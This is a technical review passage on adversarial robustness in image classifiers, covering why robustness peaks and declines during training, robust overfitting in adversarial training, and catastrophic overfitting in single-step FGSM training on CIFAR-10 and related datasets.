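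These results are strong evidence against the idea that networks gradually replace robust features with non-robust ones after epoch 50. They are weaker evidence about the first few epochs, when Benz and colleagues saw the robust features peak. They also measure how well attacks made with a surrogate network work on other networks, which can decline without the surrogate itself becoming more robust.

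### Fitting the training data exactly

Another proposed cause is the last stage of training, in which the network fits its training data exactly, or interpolates it. A large model can interpolate in many ways, and the training method determines which one it reaches. The method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias. In linear regression, for instance, gradient descent that starts from zero weights ends at the exact fit with the smallest weight vector.

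A small regression example shows why stopping early could help. The true rule is $y = x_1 + 5x_2$, where the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variances 1 and 0.01. Gradient descent starts from zero with a learning rate of 0.5 and has unlimited noiseless data. Each step removes half of the remaining error in the first weight but only 0.5% of the error in the second, because $x_2$ varies so little that a wrong weight on it barely raises the loss. An attack of Euclidean length ε can shift the prediction by up to ε times the length of the weight vector. The table gives average squared errors, measured against the correct answer for the unaltered input.

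| Steps | Error without attack | Length of weight vector | Error at ε = 0.1 | Error at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 2.21 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 5.07 | 0.26 | 1.03 |

The clean error falls throughout training, but the error under attack reaches a low point and then rises. The rise comes earlier and is stronger at the larger ε. The second input behaves like a non-robust feature that the model learns late. Gradient descent learns high-variance inputs first, and these need smaller weights for the same effect on the prediction, so this order doesn't require any special preference for robust evidence.

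In this example, the true rule is itself sensitive to the attack. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) removes that complication. It studies linear regression with more input features than training examples, where the features are normally distributed with equal variance. The labels have no noise, and the attack can move an input only in directions that leave the true answer unchanged, so a perfect model would have no error under attack.

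Let the true weight vector have a length of 1. A fitted model can be wrong in two ways. Its weights along the true direction can miss by an amount $a$, and it can have a component of length $b$ at right angles to the true direction. Without an attack, the prediction error is normally distributed with variance $a^2 + b^2$. The attack adds up to $\varepsilon b$ to the size of the error. Squaring and averaging gives:

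$$R_\varepsilon = a^2 + (1+\varepsilon^2)\,b^2 + \sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\, b\, \sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

Both kinds of mistake count equally toward the clean error, but $b$ counts for more under attack. With twice as many inputs as examples, the smallest exact fit has $a = b = 0.5$. Its error is 0.50 without an attack and 0.77 at ε = 0.4. Shrinking its weights by a fifth, as a rough stand-in for stopping early, gives $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$. This raises the clean error to 0.52 but lowers the error under attack to 0.73.

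Donhauser and colleagues proved the corresponding result for ridge regression, which penalises large weights and has much the same effect as stopping early. With noiseless data, the penalty that gave the lowest error under attack was above zero, while the one that gave the lowest clean error was zero. They also found that shallow neural networks trained on a cleaned set of MNIST 1s and 3s were more robust when training was stopped early.

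Both regression examples depend on which exact fit gradient descent finds, and a different method might find a more robust one. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that noisy labels leave no such escape. They assume that $Y = f^*(X) + \xi$, where $f^*$ is a smooth function of $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, ξ is random noise, and the training inputs cover the whole space fairly evenly. An estimator counts as interpolating if it comes within a distance $\Delta$ of every training label. They then prove a lower bound on the worst-case squared error of every such estimator under an attack of radius $r$. Up to constant factors, the bound is:

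$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} + \int \mathbb{E}\, \max_{i:\, \|X_i - x\| \le r} \big(|\xi_i| - \Delta\big)_+^2 \, dx$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, β measures the smoothness of $f^*$, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The first two terms apply to every estimator, including those that do not interpolate. The integral is the extra error from fitting the noise. This error arises because an attacker can move the input to whichever nearby training point has the noisiest label, and the interpolating model has to reproduce that label almost exactly.

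More data can make this worse, because more training points then lie within the attacker's reach. If the noise is normally distributed, the median size of the largest noise value within reach rises from 0.67 standard deviations with one point to 2.7 with 100. Peng and Yang call this effect the curse of sample size. Without an attack, some estimators in their setting fit every noisy label and still reach the best possible rate of error.

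#### What carries over to convolutional networks

Peng and Yang's extra term depends on training points lying within the attacker's reach. If images were spread evenly over the space of possible pixel values, the chance that a given training image lay within 8/255 of a test image in all 3,072 values would be about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴. Real images are far from evenly spread, but an ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 does not work by moving a test image onto a mislabelled training image. Peng and Yang's suggestion that interpolation contributes to the fragility of deep networks is therefore a hypothesis about images that does not follow from their theorem.

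The result of Donhauser and colleagues is the more relevant of the two because it needs neither noise nor nearby training points. However, a linear model has the same slope everywhere, while a convolutional network can be flat around its training images and steep around new ones. Under cross-entropy training, the weights also do not settle at an exact fit, because larger logits keep lowering the loss after the network classifies every training image correctly. Neither theorem gives an epoch at which robustness should peak.

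The stopping point that minimises clean error can differ from the one that minimises error under attack, even with perfect labels. On Fashion-MNIST, margins began to shrink after the first epoch, while test error was still falling, so fitting the training data exactly cannot have started the shrinkage.

### Distance from the starting weights

*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* links vulnerability to the size of the starting weights and the length of training. It starts from the fact that a layer with weights $W$ can enlarge a perturbation by at most a factor of $\|W\|$, the matrix's largest stretch of any input. In a network with $T$ layers and standard activation functions, the output therefore changes by at most ε times the product of the layers' factors. For a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate, each step of gradient descent can at most double a layer's $\|W\|$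 and add its final value. Let $u_i$ be the value of $\|W\|$ for the starting weights of layer $i$, and $v_i$ its value for the final weights. After $t$ steps, the bound is:

$$\gamma = \varepsilon \prod_{i=1}^{T} 2^{t}\,(u_i + 2v_i)$$

The paper's upper bound grows during training, but this does not imply its conclusion that longer training makes a network more vulnerable. For two layers whose starting and final weights all have a size of 1, the bound is about 9.4 million times ε after ten steps, and it continues to grow without limit. Yet the proof assumes that the weights converge to their final values, at which point the network cannot enlarge a perturbation.

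The paper notes that $2^t$ can be replaced by $(1+\eta L)^t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ measures the smoothness of the loss, and that this grows about linearly with $t$ when $\eta$ is small. The linear approximation holds only while $t\eta L$ is also small. If $\eta L$ is 0.01, then after 1,000 steps the exact factor is about 21,000, while the approximation gives 11. The proof also counts one update per epoch, whereas a typical CIFAR-10 epoch has 391.

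A second result in the paper assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards like a bowl in every direction:

$$\gamma = \varepsilon \prod_{i=1}^{T} \left(u_i\,(1-\mu/L)^{t} + 2v_i\right)$$

Here μ measures how strongly the loss curves. This bound shrinks as training continues because the influence of the starting weights fades. The two results imply opposite trends over time, and the loss of a convolutional network is not strongly convex.

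Both bounds limit how far the output vector can move, but they do not by themselves determine whether the label changes. Growth in weight norms, like growth in loss gradients, can therefore reflect larger outputs rather than lower robustness. Batch normalisation makes weight norms even harder to interpret because it divides out the scale of the weights before it.

The paper's curves over epochs come from graph networks. Its image experiment compared MNIST classifiers after training from different starting weights. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, robust accuracy differed by around 60 percentage points between the best and worst starting weights, although clean accuracy was similar. Starting weights can therefore have a lasting effect on robustness, but this comparison cannot show that more epochs reduce robustness. Freezing some layers partway through training would test more directly when their effect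 on robustness becomes fixed.

### Early peak, steady fall or late recovery

The explanations lead to different curves for robustness over training:

| Proposed cause | Expected curve |
|---|---|
| Logits grow, boundary stays in place | flat, with a false late rise under PGD if gradients vanish |
| Slopes grow faster than logit gaps | falls for as long as this continues |
| Robust features first, then non-robust ones | early peak, then a fall |
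| Exact fitting in linear regression | early peak, then a fall that levels off |
| Weight bound for a smooth loss | the guarantee weakens steadily |
| Weight bound for a strongly convex loss | the guarantee improves, then levels off |

On Fashion-MNIST, average margin peaked after one epoch, which is more consistent with robust features being learned first than with exact fitting. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, robust error began to rise much later, together with the test loss, which is closer to what the regression models predict. The two causes could operate at different stages of the same run. Changing the learning-rate schedule would help separate them from the effect that Gubri and colleagues found. If a peak in a network's own robustness moves with the first learning-rate cut, the order in which features are learned is unlikely to explain the peak alone.

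None of these explanations predicts a real late recovery. Slopes could eventually start to shrink relative to logit gaps, but the gradient argument doesn't explain why they would. The feature account fits poorly with the delayed-robustness experiments, where the effect appeared in networks without batch normalisation. If such networks used only robust features from the beginning, as they did on the artificial dataset, they should have resisted small attacks well before about 10,000 steps. Region migration, the only proposal meant to explain the delay, doesn't explain its timing either.

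## How does robustness change when training uses attacked images?

In multi-step adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images rises slowly, jumps at the first learning-rate cut, and then declines for the rest of the run. Accuracy on attacked training images improves throughout. Researchers call the late decline in test accuracy robust overfitting. The final network is still far more robust at 8/255 than one trained on clean images, but an earlier checkpoint from the same run is usually more robust than the final one.

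### The rise, the jump and the decline

In 2020, Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the basic number of filters. They trained it for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The attack was PGD with ten steps of size 2/255 and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

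Robust test error fell slowly over the first 100 epochs, then dropped sharply to its lowest value, 43.2%, after the first cut in the learning rate. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust error on the training images kept falling.

Clean test error fell slightly during the decline, from 13.9% to 13.4%, while the share of correctly labelled test images that stayed correctly labelled under attack fell from 66% to 56%. A researcher who tracked only clean accuracy, or only robust accuracy on the training images, would have seen steady progress. The sudden collapse in single-step training is a separate problem, because researchers can detect it by running a stronger attack on the training images.

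The decline also appears under attacks stronger than ten-step PGD. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. Between the best checkpoint, at epoch 86, and the last one, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 55.23% to 46.21% under forty-step PGD and from 54.57% to 44.89% under AutoAttack. Five runs of a related setup differed by about 0.12 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a fall of more than nine points.

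### Other datasets and attack limits

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on four datasets in 2020. They used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a PreActResNet-18 for the small images, except in the ℓ∞ run on CIFAR-10 described above.

| Dataset | Norm and limit | Best robust error | Final robust error | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
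| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, limit unclear | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

In the SVHN runs, robust error began to rise before the first learning-rate cut, so the decline does not require a cut. These runs started at a learning rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only at epoch 100. Under the ℓ2 attack, robust error was already rising after the ninth epoch.

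The ImageNet results are the largest and the least certain. They come from further training of published networks that were already robust, so they do not cover a full training run. The ℓ∞ network's robust error started at 66.4%, fell to 62.7% at one checkpoint, and then rose. Its clean error rose from 37.0% to an average of 50.5%, and both errors varied widely between the last epochs. The paper gives the attack limit for the ℓ2 network as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places.

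*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 training runs with limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. The decline is relatively mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger limits.

### TRADES and network size

Robust overfitting also affected how researchers judged new training methods. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the usual adversarial loss with:

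$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image. The second measures how much an attack changes the predicted probabilities $p$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms. The reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 looked like a large improvement over ordinary adversarial training.

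In 2020, Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code until training converged. Robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end, but these two figures appear to come from slightly different versions of PGD. With the team's own, stronger version, the best checkpoint had an error of 45.0%, which makes the increase 5.6 points.

Ordinary adversarial training reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint under the attack that Zhang and colleagues used. The apparent advantage of TRADES thus came largely from comparing its early checkpoint with a late checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training. The public TRADES code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and ended at epoch 76, right after the jump in robustness that followed the cut.

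Larger networks were more robust both at their best checkpoint and at the end of training, but their robustness still declined between the two. Doubling the width of the WideResNet lowered its best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, which left a gap of 7.0 points. In the TRADES experiments, only a PreActResNet-18 trained on a short schedule of 100 epochs showed no decline. Rice and colleagues attribute this to the small network and to the schedule, which ended before training had converged.

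### Learning-rate schedules

Because the best checkpoint usually follows the first cut in the learning rate, Rice and colleagues tested whether a gentler schedule would prevent the later decline in robustness. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under four schedules: a series of small cuts, a linear decrease, a cosine-shaped decrease, and a cycle in which the rate rises and then falls. Robust error changed more smoothly under these schedules, but it still rose after reaching its minimum, and it never got as low as it did with one abrupt cut.

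They then varied the abrupt schedule. The reference run cut the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100.

| Change to the reference run | Best robust error |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Cut at epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 | 46.9% to 47.4% |
| Starting rate of 0.3 | 48.7% |
| Starting rate of 0.5 | 51.0% |
| Rate of 0.05 after the cut | 49.3% |
| Rate of 0.006 after the cut | 46.0% |

Moving the learning rate cut forward by 40 epochs raised the best error by only 0.7 points, and a deeper cut lowered it by 0.7 points. Differences this small are not reliable with one run per setting. Keeping the learning rate too high caused the larger differences. All of the tuned schedules still led to robust overfitting.

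A short training schedule can end with robustness close to that of a longer run's best checkpoint, which removes the need to choose a checkpoint afterwards. In single-step training, a 50-epoch run with a cyclic learning rate finished with a robust error of 53.22%, compared with 53.7% for the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run with abrupt learning-rate cuts. However, too few epochs left the network undertrained, and robustness declined again with too many.

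The timing of the peak in robust accuracy also depends on more than the learning rate. When Wang and colleagues doubled the length of their 2023 run from 400 to 800 epochs, the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy moved only from epoch 86 to epoch 88. If they stretched their cyclic, cosine-shaped learning rate schedule to fit the longer run, epoch 88 came much earlier in the schedule than epoch 86 had in the shorter run.

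### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to attack held-out images after every epoch and keep the checkpoint with the lowest error on them. When Rice and colleagues did this in 2020, robust error on the held-out images closely followed robust error on the test set, so the chosen checkpoint was almost as robust as the best one.

Early stopping selects a good checkpoint but does not improve training itself. It may also slightly reduce clean accuracy. In the WideResNet run, the most robust checkpoint's clean error was half a percentage point higher than the final network's.

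They compared it with several standard remedies for overfitting, again on a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255:

| Method | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on absolute weights (ℓ1) | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights (ℓ2) | 46.4% | 51.4% or 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |

Cutout hides a random square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Both reduced the decline in robustness, but neither gave a better final network than early stopping, and combining them with early stopping brought almost no further gain. Strong weight penalties removed the gap between training and test error by preventing the network from fitting even the training images well. The paper gives two different final values for the ℓ2 penalty.

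### Why does robust accuracy decline?

Most explanations start from the fact that the network keeps fitting the attacked training images after this stops helping on new images. They differ on why this late stage of training is harmful.

#### Hard training images

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, blame the training images that are hardest to classify under attack. They record the loss on each attacked image, average it over all epochs, and call the result $\bar{L}(x)$. The score of an image is the share of images in the set that have a higher average loss, with ties counting half:

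$$d(x) = P\big(\bar{L}(x) < \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(\bar{L}(x) = \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a random image from the same set. The hardest images score close to 0 and the easiest close to 1. If five images have average losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 3.0, the first scores 0.9 and the last scores 0.1.

Liu and colleagues used PGD adversarial training at 8/255 to train a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on class-balanced subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, containing either the easiest images, random images or the hardest images. Robust test error did not worsen over time with the easiest images, but it did with random ones. With the hardest images, overfitting was more severe and training failed to produce a robust network. Standard training on the same kinds of subset showed no severe decline in clean accuracy, so hard images cause trouble mainly in adversarial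 training.

They also tracked the loss on ten groups of images, sorted by difficulty, during a run on the full training set. The loss fell fastest on the easiest group at first. Later it fell fastest on the hardest groups, while robust test error rose.

The subsets provide better evidence than the groups. An image counts as hard if its average loss over the run is high, so the network almost inevitably fits hard images last. Their late improvement could accompany the decline without causing it. The subset experiment changes the training data directly, but the easiest images also look much alike, so they differ from the others in more than difficulty.

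Liu and colleagues enlarged the training set step by step, starting with the easiest images. The added images improved robustness when they also stopped training early. Hard images therefore contain useful information, but fitting them completely harms robustness, so removing them does not fully solve the problem.

#### Labels that no longer fit the image

Some of the hardest CIFAR-10 images that Liu and colleagues found were ambiguous or mislabeled. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* credits Dong and colleagues (2022) with a related explanation, that attacks themselves create label noise. The attack alters the image, but the training label still assigns 100% probability to the original class.

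For example, suppose 70% of people would call a blurry photograph a cat and 30% a dog. An attack weakens the evidence until only 55% would choose cat. The prediction that best matches these opinions gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, and its average loss over the opinions is 0.69. The training label still assigns "cat" a probability of 1. A network that predicts 0.99 for "cat" has almost no training loss on this image, but its average loss over the opinions is 2.08. It may also have had to memorise details of this one photograph to become so confident.

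This explanation fits the greater decline at larger ε, since a stronger attack can remove more of the evidence. If it is correct, label smoothing might help, because it lowers the target probability of the labelled class and spreads the rest over the other classes. Wang and colleagues used a smoothing level of 0.1 in their 2023 experiments, and their runs on the original images still lost almost ten points. Label noise could still be a cause, because smoothing every label equally cannot correct labels that are more wrong for some images than for others.

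#### A sharper loss surface

Another proposed cause is the sharpness of the loss, meaning how quickly it rises as the weights change. Sharpness can matter because the loss on new images is lowest at slightly different weights from the loss on the training images.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, with training loss $\frac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ and test loss $\frac{1}{2}\lambda (w - 0.1)^2$. The constant $\lambda$ is the curvature, which measures sharpness. Training ends at $w = 0$, where the training loss is zero and the test loss is $0.005\lambda$. The test loss is therefore 0.05 for a curvature of 10 and 0.5 for a curvature of 100.

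*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists sharp loss surfaces and the memorisation of non-robust training examples as the main factors that earlier experiments had suggested. The two are compatible, since a network may have to move to a sharper part of the loss surface to fit its hardest images.

#### From the learning-rate cut to rising curvature

Xu and Zhang, in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, use the link between sharpness and the learning-rate schedule to explain both the jump in robustness at the first learning-rate cut and the decline that follows. In their main experiments, they trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the same schedule as Rice and colleagues. At each epoch, they estimated the curvature of the loss in the 20 sharpest directions.

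The first part of the explanation is that a high learning rate keeps the network away from sharp regions. If the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, its slope is $\lambda w$, and a step with learning rate η changes $w$ to $(1 - \eta\lambda)w$. When $\eta\lambda$ is greater than 2, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started. Training usually adds momentum, which carries over a fraction κ of each step to the next. The curvature then has to satisfy

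$$\lambda < \frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta}$$

With the usual κ of 0.9, the curvature limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. Before the first learning-rate cut, the network cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 38.

The cut also reduces random movement, which explains the jump. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights keep shaking around their average position. Xu and Zhang measure the effect of this shaking on the loss by multiplying the curvature λ by $\sigma^2$, the variance of the weights in the same direction. Once the shaking has reached a steady level, the product is

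$$\lambda\sigma^2 = \frac{\eta}{1-\kappa} \cdot \frac{\gamma}{2 - \eta\lambda/(1+\kappa)}$$

where γ is the variance of the batch gradients. Immediately after the cut, λ and γ are almost unchanged and η is ten times smaller, so the product drops sharply. Robust error falls on both training and test images.

The lower learning rate then allows the network to enter sharper regions, and adversarial training pushes it toward them. An attack adds roughly ε times the size of the input gradient to the loss. Xu and Zhang show that this adds a positive term proportional to ε to the curvature. They argue that fitting the attacked images closely concentrates this term in a few directions, which makes those directions very sharp.

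In their measurements, curvature under adversarial training stayed low until epoch 100. Between epochs 100 and 150, the highest curvatures rose about fourfold and the gradient variance about twofold, while robust training error fell and robust test error rose. In standard training, curvature also grew after the first learning-rate cut but dropped almost to zero after the second, whereas in adversarial training it stayed high and kept growing.

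The following example uses the measured ratios with invented starting values of 10 for the curvature and 1 for the gradient variance:

| Time | η | λ | γ | λσ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the first cut | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Shortly after it | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 50 epochs later | 0.01 | 40 | 2 | 0.11 |

The product falls at the cut and then doubles, as the explanation requires. However, nearly all the later growth comes from gradient variance. Higher curvature adds little because the weights also fluctuate less in directions of higher curvature. Curvature would contribute more if it were close to the limit of 380.

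The PAC-Bayesian bound that Xu and Zhang start from also does not by itself show why test loss should rise while training loss falls. It limits the expected test loss to the sum of the average training loss, a penalty for how much training has shifted and narrowed the distribution of the weights, and some constants. The product $\lambda\sigma^2$ belongs to the average training loss, and robust training loss fell during these epochs. The main part of the penalty stayed roughly constant between cuts.

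Their comparison of batch sizes raises a similar difficulty. Larger batches greatly reduced the gradient variance and left the curvature about the same, so $\lambda\sigma^2$ should have been smaller, yet the late decline was stronger. Xu and Zhang attribute the stronger decline to the penalty, so they use one part of the bound to explain the decline over time and another to explain the difference between batch sizes.

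Part of the measured curvature could also reflect the size of the weights. If the weights before a batch normalisation layer shrink by half, the network's outputs stay the same, but the curvature with respect to those weights quadruples. Weight decay pushes weights toward zero throughout training. The experiments show that curvature and robust overfitting tend to appear together, including in a larger WideResNet and on CIFAR-100, but they are weaker evidence that curvature causes the decline.

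### Weight averaging and weight perturbation

Weight averaging evaluates a running average of the network's weights in place of the latest ones. After each step, it updates the average $\bar{\theta}$ as follows:

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow \tau\bar{\theta} + (1-\tau)\theta$$

The 2023 recipe of Wang and colleagues averages weights with τ = 0.995, so weights from 200 steps ago count about 37% as much as the newest. With 2,048 images per batch, 200 steps are about eight epochs. An average over so few epochs can smooth out differences between neighbouring checkpoints, but it cannot preserve the network from epoch 86 until epoch 400. This fits their results on the original images, where robust accuracy fell by almost ten points although the general recipe includes weight averaging.

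Adversarial weight perturbation, AWP, attacks the weights as well as the images. Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2020. At each step, the method finds a small change $v$ to the weights that raises the loss on the attacked images, then updates the weights to lower the loss at that worse position:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta + v, x + \delta, y)$$

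In a sharp region, even a small change to the weights gives a high loss, so this objective favours flatter regions. In Xu and Zhang's experiments, where the limit on $v$ was 0.01, AWP reduced the late growth of both curvature and gradient variance but left the network with a higher robust training loss. They suggest that AWP restricts some useful directions too much and that a more selective penalty could do better.

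AWP improves the level of robustness as well as the shape of the curve. In Wang and colleagues' comparison table, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with AWP reaches 56.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Rice and colleagues' wider WideResNet-34-20 reaches 53.42%, both without additional images. AWP's success supports the view that sharpness matters, but AWP also prevents the network from fitting its training images completely, so the result doesn't show whether sharpness or one of the other explanations is responsible.

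### More training data

Enough additional images can remove the decline altogether. Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into new images in a series of steps, to generate further pictures for each CIFAR-10 class. The model was a published one that Karras and colleagues had already trained, without images from outside the dataset. The robust networks then trained with TRADES on a mixture of original and generated images. The 2023 results for a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, over 400 epochs, were:

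| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

As the number of generated images grows, the best checkpoint comes later and robustness declines less after it. With 500,000 generated images or more, the last checkpoint is about as robust as the best. Every epoch covered 50,000 images, so these networks trained no longer than the one without generated images.

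The difference comes from how often the network trains on the same image. At the default mixture of 30% original images, a run of 400 epochs draws generated images 14 million times, so each one appears about 280 times in a set of 50,000 and about 28 times in a set of 500,000. As the training set grew, robust accuracy on the training images fell while test accuracy improved, so the larger sets were too varied for the network to fit completely.

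Longer training helps again when generated images are added. In a separate series with 20 million generated images and larger batches, the best checkpoint of a 400-epoch run came at epoch 370, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 63.69%, compared with 63.84% at the end of the run. Extending the run to 2,400 epochs raised the final accuracy to 67.30%. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

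The 2,400-epoch run also shows that repeating the original photographs does not in itself harm robustness. One fifth of its training images were originals, so each original photograph appeared about 480 times. In the run without generated images, robustness peaked after only 86 passes. The harm seems to depend on whether the network can reduce its loss by memorising the whole training set.

Generated images improve robustness more when they are realistic. With one million generated images, AutoAttack accuracy was 63.35% when the diffusion model took 20 steps per image, but 57.78% when it took five, which produced much poorer images. Training with the poorer images still gave a better result than training with no generated images.

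Rice and colleagues' 2020 run with extra machine-labelled images fluctuated widely between epochs but had already avoided a severe decline. The 2023 results were much steadier. Weight averaging is a likely reason, since it smooths out such fluctuations.

Training on additional data also tests the sharpness explanation. When Xu and Zhang added images labelled by a classifier, robust error was lower than in ordinary adversarial training, but curvature did not fall as consistently as with AWP. A network can therefore become more robust on new images without its loss surface flattening to a comparable degree. This favours explanations in which the network memorises its training images and high curvature often accompanies that memorisation.

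### Does the decline persist in current recipes?

Recent work still treats robust overfitting as a problem for networks trained only on the original dataset. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as a gradual loss of test robustness as training continues, and lists AWP and a form of label smoothing among the proposed remedies.

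Checkpoint selection is also still normal practice. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) follows a benchmark protocol that trains for 100 epochs at 8/255 and measures validation accuracy under ten-step PGD after each epoch to choose a checkpoint. The paper is about single-step training, but multi-step training with weight averaging gave the highest robust accuracy in its main comparison on CIFAR-10.

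Many of the most robust networks, by contrast, train on large numbers of generated images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a WideResNet-70-16 by Wang first on CIFAR-100 and fifth on CIFAR-10. This is probably the largest network from the 2023 experiments, which trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The detailed comparisons of best and last checkpoints in those experiments cover only a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, so they do not show how many generated images other datasets or larger networks would need.

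*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes to solve robust overfitting by changing the attack used in training. Ordinary adversarial training searches for the image change that most increases a substitute for classification error, such as cross-entropy. The proposed method searches for the change that gives a wrong class the largest lead over the correct one, but still updates the weights using a smooth loss. The thesis reports in one place that this eliminates robust overfitting and in another that it mitigates it. The usual attack loss may contribute to the decline in robustness, but it is not sufficient to cause it, because TRADES also attacks a substitute for classification error and showed no decline when trained with 500,000 generated images.

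## Why can robustness collapse within a single epoch?

Training on a single-step attack such as FGSM takes far less computation than training on PGD, but it can fail suddenly. For many epochs, the network becomes more robust to both attacks. Then, within an epoch, its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero while its accuracy under FGSM jumps. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

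Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a typical case in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the collapse either. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports that in a similar run from 2026, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% during the 100 batches that contained the collapse.

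### Step size and starting point

In their 2020 experiments, Wong and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at ε = 8/255, with a learning rate that rose to 0.2 and then fell. Each training attack took one step of size α, and clipping kept the perturbation within ε. They tested the networks with 50 steps of PGD and ten random restarts.

| Start of the training attack | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
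|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point within ε | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point within ε | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point within ε | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In a finer sweep of the step size α, robustness improved up to 10/255, and steps larger than 11/255 led to collapse. Training on seven-step PGD with the same speed-ups gave 50.69% robust accuracy, but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

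Wong and colleagues suspected that the attacks used in the failed training runs were too uniform. FGSM from the original image changes every pixel value by the full ε, and so does a step of 16/255 from a random point, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this in 2020 by running PGD training with every pixel value changed by the full ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so a lack of smaller changes does not by itself cause collapse.

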